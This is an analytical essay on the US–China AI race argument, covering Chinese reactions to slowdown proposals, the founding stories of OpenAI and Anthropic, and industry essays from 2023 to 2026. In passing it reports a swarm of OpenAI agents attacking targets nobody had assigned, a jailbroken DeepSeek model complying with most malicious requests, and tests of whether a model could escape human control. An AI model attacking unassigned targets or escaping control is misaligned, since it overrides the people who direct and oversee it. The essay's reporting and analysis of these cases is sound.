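The best measurements of a Chinese response concern chip restrictions. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied open language-model projects to build on them. Around major US policy events, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for projects associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls. Chinese research also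 shifted towards methods that need less computing power. Other things were happening in AI at the same time, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the controls caused the change.

If the US restrictions did lead Chinese developers to share more open models, then American pressure has changed how China develops AI, but it has not caused a rush to AGI. The study measured responses to restrictions, which could have had the same effect even if nobody in Washington had used the word "race". It is plausible that race rhetoric has pushed Beijing towards AGI, but nobody has documented it.

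Washington and Beijing share the blame, since each has pointed to the other's ambitions to explain its own. In the 2017 plan, the State Council justified China's effort partly by saying that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a national strategy. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan.

### Chinese reactions to the slowdown proposals

Chinese state media covered the warnings from American labs in September 2026. On 10 September, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (Cowhig, 2026, *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*).

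The reaction to Amodei's essay two days later was much colder. The essay proposed a slowdown alongside continued chip controls and warned that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Asked about that argument on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) went further and accused the American companies of trying to protect their dominance. One analyst told the newspaper that the leaders wanted "to convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". The newspaper noted that the essay came out a day after news of Anthropic's plans to go public. It also listed the company's recent computing deals, including one worth $45 billion with Nscale and one worth more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon,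 and argued that a company that really wanted to slow down would not be buying so much computing power.

Global Times is a state newspaper, and all the analysts it quoted agreed with its conclusion. But David Sacks made a similar charge in the United States, so it is not only Chinese propaganda. It also describes a real difficulty with the proposal. If both countries slowed down equally while the chip controls stayed in place, China would remain behind, and the controls might put it further behind. A Chinese official who fully accepted the warnings about AI's dangers could still reject those terms.

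Other Chinese responses suggest officials and companies take the risks seriously. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which came out the same month, includes loss of control among its risks. Thorbecke cites a count in which only 3.6% of 857 model releases since 2021 came with a safety report from the developer, but says leading Chinese labs have recently begun to do better. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of the most serious risks, and DeepSeek paid for an assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that making recursive self-improvement safe will require international cooperation.

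### A DeepSeek researcher's case for racing

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run quickly on a chip. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes at length from his blog post of 13 September, in which he predicted that AI would write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. He mourned the loss of a craft he had spent years learning. But if he slacked off or even sabotaged DeepSeek's training, he wrote, other companies' models would still end his career, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

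Liu thought AI might lead either to a kind of communism, in which everyone lived much better, or to the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies keep the best technology for themselves. He did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to share theirs. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted he was being dramatic. He had joined DeepSeek and stayed for the same reason, hoping that giving away powerful models might make the *Cyberpunk* future a little less likely.

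He makes the counterfactual argument with the countries reversed, saying that an open Chinese company should build AGI before a closed American one does. He also uses the same wartime comparison. If people on both sides find the argument convincing, each side's work gives the other a reason to hurry.

His fear for his career concerns "other companies", some of which are Chinese, and would make sense without any rivalry between countries. Only his distrust of Anthropic gives him a reason to want a Chinese lab near the front. He also said this distrust was one reason he chose his employer, so the post is better evidence than a general opinion about geopolitics, although he wrote it after making that choice.

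The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, according to Park (2026) in the South Korean outlet iNews24. Liu then wrote that he had not meant to attack Anthropic and that the views were his own. DeepSeek did not endorse the post, and as of 18 September it had not asked him to remove it. Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu on Chinese technology forums, and thinks that Chinese technologists who once felt they shared a project with their American colleagues are coming to see them as motivated by hostility to China. The comments suggest that the American race argument has reached people in China and angered some of them, though online comments are a poor sample of what researchers believe.

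### What would change the assessment

Present evidence suggests that several Chinese labs want AGI, while the government mainly wants to use AI in the economy and the military. The clearest sign that the government's aims had changed would be if it concentrated scarce chips in one lab or a few. Lifting its limits on buying American chips would also suggest a change if the chips went to training the largest models. So would a follow-up to the Five-Year Plan that backed the plan's mention of AGI with a budget, a deadline and a responsible ministry.

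If a Chinese lab moved clearly ahead of the American labs, that would weaken the idea that Chinese companies are content to follow. If the leading Chinese labs stopped releasing their best models, the reason would be harder to interpret. It might mean that Beijing now sees the models as strategic assets, but a company could also withhold them to earn more money or prevent misuse.

A Chinese commitment that outsiders could check, such as limits on self-improving AI with inspections of large computing sites, would be evidence against a race. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in late 2026, the Chinese account of their talks included a line about keeping AI "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. If that law required tests for loss of control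 and let regulators hold back models that failed, Beijing would be accepting delays to its own labs. A government intent on reaching AGI first would be reluctant to do that.

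## The rival in the founding stories of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founders set out in 2015 to build AGI before Google, the rival they feared. Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI two years later. The founders were already using the counterfactual argument by then, and China came into it later.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", set up as a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world. Altman didn't explain why he thought AI couldn't be stopped, and Musk didn't ask, replying only "Probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes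 the exchange in its collection of messages from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and from the company's own posts.

Google owned DeepMind, a London lab that Demis Hassabis and two others had founded in 2010. Musk had invested in it early, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). By February 2016 he was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told him that they too feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". They said this while objecting to Musk's demands for control of OpenAI, which they thought could make him a dictator. In a 2018 message quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Shivon Zilis, who kept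 Musk informed about OpenAI, wrote that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down.

OpenAI's founders feared that a company, rather than a country, would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The emails offer little evidence that Hassabis wanted such an advantage. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes him as more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries.

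Musk and Altman gave similar accounts when the lawsuit came to trial in 2026. Musk testified that OpenAI grew out of an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's. He said Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman said the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Both men had reasons to make their motives sound good. The emails are better evidence because the founders wrote them at the time, although the archive is incomplete and partly redacted. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

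Fear of Google made OpenAI more willing to speed up. In January 2018 Musk told the others that they were on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and by December he thought they needed billions of dollars a year. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) traces the company's turn towards profit largely to the cost of computing power. Microsoft, which provided much of the money, also wanted a way to compete with Google. This is a documented case of rivalry pushing a lab with a safety mission to grow faster, but both rivals were American.

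### China enters in 2017

On 21 July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about China's new AI plan. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and added that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, start a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually become a "government project", for which he gave no date.

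The founders were already considering a for-profit structure. Eight days earlier, Brockman had told Zilis that he, Musk and Sutskever all thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. The day before Musk sent the article, an update from Sutskever had listed designing the for-profit structure among the next tasks. China gave them another reason to make the change. Musk also thought China was likely to steal OpenAI's work, which is a different worry from a Chinese lab reaching AGI first.

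Altman made a much stronger claim to US intelligence officials that year. According to a New Yorker account cited by Transformer, he told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

That is one official's opinion, but the other evidence fits it fairly well. Beijing's 2017 plan set no goal of building AGI. If Altman believed that a huge Chinese project was under way, it should have come up when the founders were arguing about how to raise money, but in the published emails from those months they keep returning to Google. They could have discussed China by phone, or in the lines blacked out after Brockman's phrase "government project". Altman may also have sincerely assumed that China was attempting what he wanted to do himself,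 since he had used nearly the same phrase for his own plan in 2015.

OpenAI's public case to Congress was milder. In April 2018 its strategy and communications director, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, testified to a House subcommittee about ethics, jobs and the measurement of AI progress. Clark (2018) said success in these areas would help keep the United States "a globally competitive place to invent and apply AI".

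### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter, published that same month, names no rival company or country. In it, OpenAI warns that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

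Brockman explained some of the thinking in an email that January. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He wanted OpenAI to convey a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that it would not risk destroying the world in a close race. That phrase reverses the Cold War slogan that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang later recalled. In the inequality for when racing is worthwhile, Brockman was assigning a low *H* to a rival's victory.

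But the promise covers only rivals that OpenAI considers value-aligned. Its founders suspected DeepMind of wanting to rule the world, so they would probably not have applied the clause to the competitor they feared most, and a Chinese lab would have been even less likely to qualify. The charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A researcher who took both passages seriously would have reason to keep up with the leaders for years and stop competing only near the end of the race.

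OpenAI repeated the promise for some time. A 2019 draft announcement of its for-profit arm said OpenAI would merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) described the clause as a commitment to help others instead of racing them. OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger later that year, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), but the board's brief removal of Altman prompted the talks.

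The promise is missing from *Our principles* (2026), in which Altman set out how OpenAI would pursue its mission. He expects periods when the company will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it continues, but he doesn't say what would trigger them or that OpenAI would stop competing. He warns that a "small handful of companies" will control superintelligence, and OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, was plainly one of them.

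### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI for much the same reason that OpenAI's founders had set themselves against Google. The seven founders had been senior people at OpenAI, and they started Anthropic in 2021, the year after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. Transformer attributes the departure to alarm at how fast OpenAI was moving.

Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that some safety problems appear only in very capable models, so a lab that wanted to study them would need such models, even though building them might speed up the whole field. The essay also warned that rapid progress could start races in which companies or countries released AI systems they had no good reason to trust. On this account, the harm comes from careless competition, whoever the competitors are, and the remedy is a careful lab at or near the frontier.

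By September 2026, the rival in the story was more definite. In his essay on pacing, Amodei traced the company's dilemma back to "the beginning of Anthropic" and listed leaving AI to "authoritarian powers" as one of the downsides of not building it.

The founders may well have worried about China in 2021. But that worry can't explain why they left OpenAI, because moving from one American lab to another does nothing to keep AGI from the Chinese government. The move makes sense only if it matters which American lab is ahead. Distrust of OpenAI's speed is a reason to found Anthropic, while fear of authoritarian states is only a reason for someone in a democracy to build AGI. Amodei's retelling emphasizes the fear of authoritarian states, although in the same essay he also blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom.

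| Date | Text | Rival | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman's email to Musk | Google | Google gets AGI first | A nonprofit lab that gets there before it |
| July 2017 | Musk's and Brockman's emails | China, as a thief | China takes OpenAI's work | A for-profit company, later a government project |
| 2017 | Altman's reported pitch to intelligence officials | China, as a builder of AGI | OpenAI falls behind | Billions in government funding |
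| April 2018 | OpenAI's charter | None named | A late race with no time for safety | Stay at the cutting edge, then help a trustworthy leader |
| 2023 | *Core Views on AI Safety* | Careless companies or countries | They release AI that nobody should trust | A careful lab that studies frontier models |
| April 2026 | Altman's *Our principles* | A handful of companies | They control superintelligence | Give as many people as possible access to AI |
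| September 2026 | Amodei's essay on pacing | Authoritarian powers and hasty competitors | Repressive states get AI, or companies build it recklessly | Build carefully and limit the pace |

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that the labs' public language had shifted over the previous two years from benefits for all humanity to a contest with China. She thinks the shift was practical, because competition with China was almost the only theme that could win bipartisan support for government spending. She also finds in Altman's and Amodei's early writings a deep conviction that the winner of AI takes all and that the main threat is an adversary who wins. If she is right about those writings, the labs could bring their old argument to Washington with China as the new adversary.

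What OpenAI's founders said about their rivals seems to have depended on the audience at least as much as on the year. They talked about Google among themselves, about humanity to the researchers they wanted to hire, and about national competition to the government. Altman was already warning officials about China in 2017 and left it out of the principles he published in 2026, so the dates don't show a single switch from Google to China. Most people choose their arguments to suit their listeners, so this doesn't prove that the founders were insincere about China, but it does make their speeches to officials a poor guide to why they started the companies.

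### What the story offers a recruit

OpenAI's founders told their story partly to recruit people. While drafting the launch announcement in December 2015, Musk wrote that its whole point was to attract top talent. The draft described the pay as low by the field's standards and expressed hope that the goal and the structure would matter more. OpenAI was offering its founding team $175,000 a year and a small stake in Y Combinator's startups, while Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one member about $1.25 million.

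When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, he reported that the team was in high spirits and was saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The day after the launch, OpenAI also raised every employee's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. Two years later, Brockman was still calling the "moral high ground" the company's biggest tool.

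A recruit who fears AI may think it wrong to help build something so dangerous. According to the founders' story, however, refusing would only make it more likely that the wrong people succeed. If she accepts this, she can do fascinating work on the most advanced models and regard it as a way of reducing the risk.

According to the counterfactual argument in this offer, the recruit's work will hardly affect when AGI arrives. But the founders also believed that a few excellent hires would decide whether OpenAI could catch Google, and people that important probably speed up the field as well. Both claims can be true only if she can change who wins without much changing how fast everyone goes, which is hard to believe in a close race, where each lab responds to the others' progress.

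Changing the rival from Google to China also changes what a safety researcher can do if she has doubts. When the rival was Google, she could talk to people at DeepMind, compare its conduct with OpenAI's, and switch sides or start another lab, as Anthropic's founders did. She would find it much harder to check what a Chinese lab intends. And if the contest is between countries, every American lab is on her side, so even one that disappoints her may look better than a Chinese one. The China version therefore sets a lower standard for her employer, though staff may or may not have acted on it.

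### The founders' defence

Amodei's best defence of building frontier models is that safety researchers need models worth studying. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because alignment work on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. On this view, a safety-minded lab had to help build capable models before it could learn how to make them safe, and it can now support a slower pace without contradicting itself. He also relies on his idea of a "race to the top" in safety practices.

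An obvious objection to founding a careful lab is that it adds a competitor. Musk had invested in DeepMind before he helped found OpenAI to rival it, and OpenAI staff then left to found Anthropic. In January 2016, an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that OpenAI's approach of giving away research might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever answered that OpenAI would share less as it came closer to AGI, but this did not address the danger of adding another strong lab to the race.

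Altman's claim that nobody could stop AI was also more doubtful in 2015 than it later became. If Google really had all the money, computers and talent, as Musk testified, then slowing down AGI might have required an agreement with only one company. By 2026 the claim was much easier to believe, because several American companies were building frontier models and Chinese labs were close behind. OpenAI's founders had helped create this competition by acting on the claim.

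## Essays and policy papers from inside the industry, 2023–2026

Since 2023, investors, executives and former employees of AI companies have published their own versions of the race argument, naming China as the rival, as OpenAI's founders had named Google. They drew very different conclusions from it. Marc Andreessen wanted almost no safety rules, and Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted a government project. By late 2026 Dario Amodei, also citing China, wanted the whole industry to slow down.

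### Three versions from 2023 and 2024

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. A few months earlier, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. Andreessen called the fear that AI would kill everyone a category error, arguing that a machine has no motives of its own. He wrote that the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI and use it to control populations. He proposed following Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose", and told the West to pursue AI "as hard as we possibly can". He argued that companies should be free to build as fast as they liked and that open-source AI should spread without restriction.

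Andreessen's evidence is the Chinese government's surveillance and its own statements about AI. He does not estimate how far ahead the United States is or how much safety rules would reduce that lead. His conclusion depends heavily on his first claim, that AI can't be dangerous by itself. If that is true, going faster adds no risk of catastrophe, and any chance of beating China is worth taking. A reader who thinks there is even a 5% chance of losing control of AI would have to weigh that danger against the danger of China winning, and Andreessen offers no way to do so. His open-source proposal would also help China, because Chinese labs can download the models.

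Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control much more seriously. He had worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in spring 2024, and that June he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 165 pages. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms added roughly another threefold, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. On that trend, he thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He expected AI systems to then take over AI research, which might fit a decade of progress into a year or less.

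He wanted the United States to use part of its lead at this point, because developers might find that their methods for controlling AI had stopped working, and only a country well ahead could take several months to find new ones. To protect that lead, he wanted the labs to guard their models and research secrets from Chinese spies, and he expected the government to take over the effort by 2027 or 2028. Better security would lengthen the lead without speeding anyone up. But he also wanted enormous computing clusters built in the United States as quickly as possible, which would speed up everyone's progress.

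Aschenbrenner's technical forecast has held up well. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that recursive self-improvement had started across the industry. Aschenbrenner's forecast about China has less support. He expected Beijing to make an all-out effort once it understood the stakes, but its public plans still show no such effort. He cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which a better-equipped coalition quickly destroyed a large Iraqi army, as evidence that a technological lead could be decisive. Unlike China, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so that war is a poor guide to a conflict with China.

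In 2024 he also founded a fund, Situational Awareness LP, to invest in companies that would profit if his forecast was right. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that it managed more than $1.5 billion. The fund suggests that he believed the forecast, but it also gives him a financial interest in the construction boom he recommended.

In a much shorter article in the *Washington Post* that July, Sam Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian governments would, and that there was "no third option". He asked for better security at the labs, many more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. As evidence that rivals wanted to win, he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, and China's goal of leading in AI by 2030. That goal comes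 from the 2017 plan, which did not aim at AGI. The article was less hostile to regulation than Andreessen's essay, but the infrastructure he asked for was also what OpenAI most needed to grow.

### The "entente" and the response to DeepSeek

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is mostly about the diseases AI might cure and the poverty it might end. In a section on peace and government, he recommended an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up its AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would then use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and might eventually give up competing. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of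 the moment the Cold War ended and democracy seemed to have won.

Amodei's strategy required a clear lead, even if only temporary, and speed was one way to get it. He did not explain why a nuclear-armed government would wait while its rivals gained permanent superiority, and Rendall and colleagues later emphasised the danger that it would not.

In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones and reportedly cost far less to train. Many commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei replied within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of capability had been falling steadily for years, and that DeepSeek's costs roughly fit that trend. He thought DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, matched American models that were seven to ten months older.

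The essay's main argument rested on Amodei's expectation that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would probably be built in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might gain a military lead by devoting more of its AI to weapons. If China could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while, and AI's ability to improve AI might make that advantage last. He therefore saw DeepSeek's success as a reason to enforce export controls better.

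The controls had not widened the American lead by the following year. In May 2026, Anthropic still described it as "at least several months". The company blames smuggling and copying, and if it is right, stricter enforcement would help. But the lead may also have failed to widen because chips matter less than Amodei thought.

In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI took DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It supported export controls, but it also asked for measures to help itself and its American competitors: federal policy that would override the growing number of state AI laws, voluntary cooperation between companies and the government on safety, more government use of AI, and government help with building data centres. OpenAI wanted the right to train models on copyrighted material too, and warned that if Chinese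 developers had free access to data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

That last claim is very strong, and OpenAI offered little evidence for it. Labs need more than data, and by most accounts Chinese labs were much shorter of chips. American publishers were already suing OpenAI over its use of their work. Amodei had responded to the same model mainly by asking for limits on China, whereas OpenAI also asked for fewer limits on itself.

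### *The Adolescence of Technology*

By January 2026 Amodei was warning about AI in much stronger terms. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of about 50 million AI systems, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. He worried that such a country might turn against humanity, help terrorists, put many people out of work or change the world too quickly for anyone to adjust. He also worried that a government or company might use it to seize power. His leading example was the Chinese Communist Party, but he also included AI companies like his own.

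He still rejected slowing down. If companies in democracies stopped or slowed, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. He allowed one exception, which was that denying China chips for a few years would give democracies a "buffer" they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. This is the same idea as Aschenbrenner's, except that the extra time comes from holding China back and does not require the United States to hurry.

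In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote that Amodei's essay was good in many respects but had serious complaints. He agreed with Amodei about export controls but thought that such an adversarial view of China would not lead to good outcomes. He also objected that Amodei had committed Anthropic to racing by saying that others would go ahead regardless, which left room only for modest measures against a danger that, by Amodei's own account, might kill everyone.

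Mowshowitz was angriest about how the essay treated people more worried than Amodei. The essay warned against "doomerism" and described some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 as quasi-religious. It also said the pessimists' case assumed an AI obsessed with a single narrow goal. Mowshowitz called this a straw man, because power would be just as useful to an AI with a hundred goals as to an AI with one. A more cynical piece in Quartz read the essay partly as a way to present Anthropic as the only company worrying aloud.

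Amodei also applied different standards of proof to the essay's two main fears. He faulted the pessimists for treating a conceptual argument about AI's incentives as definitive proof. But his own claim that authoritarian governments could not be persuaded to slow down was also a conceptual argument about incentives, and he treated it as nearly settled even though nobody had seriously tried to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing.

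### Anthropic's two scenarios

The company made its fullest case about China that May in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. In the first scenario, the United States closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese labs from copying American models. By 2028 the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second scenario, it does neither, Chinese labs catch up, and the best models help authoritarian governments automate repression.

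The paper's strongest evidence is about computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimated that with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Anthropic's paper explains in more detail than Amodei's essays how a lead in AI could become a military advantage. The company's Mythos Preview model could find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the paper argues, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had prepared. The paper also argues that new AI abilities could reach the battlefield in weeks, and that AI research could speed up work on chips and biotechnology.

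The company cites a US government test as evidence that Chinese labs are less careful. Under a common jailbreaking method, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The test is good evidence that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but much weaker evidence about whether their developers would lose control of a superintelligence.

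Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and preferred to describe a continuing contest. Even so, its policy requests all served to widen the American lead: tighter chip controls, action against copying, and faster use and export of American AI. It expected a comfortable lead to make careful development and talks with China easier. It did not ask American labs to slow down, though its chief executive did so four months later.

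### The turn towards pacing

Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement in June 2026. The next month, staff at several frontier labs released an open letter calling for the ability to pace AI development. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed it. Anthropic said in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that its June research pointed to the need for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". Amodei also complained that politics was moving too slowly. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI had gone from barely producing a working line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

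In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a position similar to Anthropic's. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes his statement that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* came out on 12 September. In it, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

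He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
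3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. It would have to be very easy to verify, or so narrow that cheating would not be disastrous.

The first step resembles a practice in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. It doesn't slow AI development by itself, but without it no company could trust another's promise to slow down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, writes that no lab had taken such measures alone before, but considers them modest.

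Amodei argued that in the second step, democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, because Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed more. He therefore wanted to lengthen that lead. He asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres in other countries (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He thought these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

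Amodei asked for less speed without giving up the race argument. Neither of his reasons for slowing down was about China, and he had not become less worried about a Chinese lead. In January he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In his November follow-up, he no longer ruled out slowing, but he still called "stopping or pausing" infeasible and undesirable, partly because of authoritarian states.

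The change probably mattered inside Anthropic. In January, employees who wanted a substantial slowdown were contradicting the chief executive's published view, but by the end of September that view had changed to support one. Employees who wanted a longer slowdown than the lead over China allowed still had to explain why China would not win.

Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause but stayed out of the industry's later joint calls for a slowdown. According to Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026), he was the first rival executive to endorse Amodei's essay, within about an hour. Mok accepts that the executives may be sincerely worried but points out that they also had large financial and political interests in the outcome.

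### What Anthropic did next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. The first three would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. The fourth would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. After building a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. The fifth would let the government block models that reached dangerous levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

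Anthropic also took some steps alone. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay* that the company had adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed a training run.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much these measures would delay two milestones. The first is full automation of AI research, and the second, which comes later, is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. If, from January 2027, every leading developer's models had to wait 60 to 90 days, the first milestone would come about two months later and the second three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait over the same period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The training delay lasted six weeks, but Anthropic continued its other research, so the group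 estimates from its model that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low and that all the figures are very uncertain.

Anthropic's voluntary delays were far shorter than three months, the lowest official estimate of the American lead, so fear of China does little to explain why they were so short. Competition with OpenAI and Google is a likelier reason, because either company could overtake Anthropic well before a Chinese lab did. Amodei's second step, which would bind the American companies together, addresses this problem.

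### Is the harm of a Chinese lead shown or assumed?

Amodei's rule makes sense only if a Chinese lead would be a disaster. In the September essay he says it would be a grave danger because Chinese projects would take risks that American companies avoid. If the projects survived those risks, they could dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States should not fall far behind, but calls the argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He points out that a country with a better model would still need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers to produce drones. A lead would matter only if it were large enough to defeat the other side's defences and lasted longer than the gap between two model releases.

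Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's fearing that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that it will obey governments. Bauschard doubts that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories and armies irrelevant. He adds that a huge American lead might make Beijing think it had little time left to act, and cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that China might move against Taiwan before the lead became permanent.

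Bauschard's main objection is a good one. Amodei skips most of the steps between a better model and military domination, and Anthropic's May paper supplies only some of them. The paper's account of cyberattacks is fairly convincing, because software can spread quickly and needs no new factories, but it does not show that a country a few months behind would be defenceless. The charge of contradiction is weaker, because Amodei does mention that Chinese labs might lose control of their AI, and treats domination as the danger that remains if they don't.

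Other critics thought Amodei had appointed himself to a role that belonged to someone else. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused him of promoting an AI cold war while denying that he was doing so.

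### The charge that slowing helps China

Supporters of racing also attacked the plan. A month before the September essay, Mark Zuckerberg had argued that slowing American model releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk. Douglas (2026), in *AI: Between Two Monsters*, a commentary in the conservative Patriot Post, accepted that Amodei might be right about the danger but thought his plan impossible because it required the United States to hold back before it knew whether China would do the same. Douglas added that smugglers would still get chips into China and Chinese spies could still steal American models.

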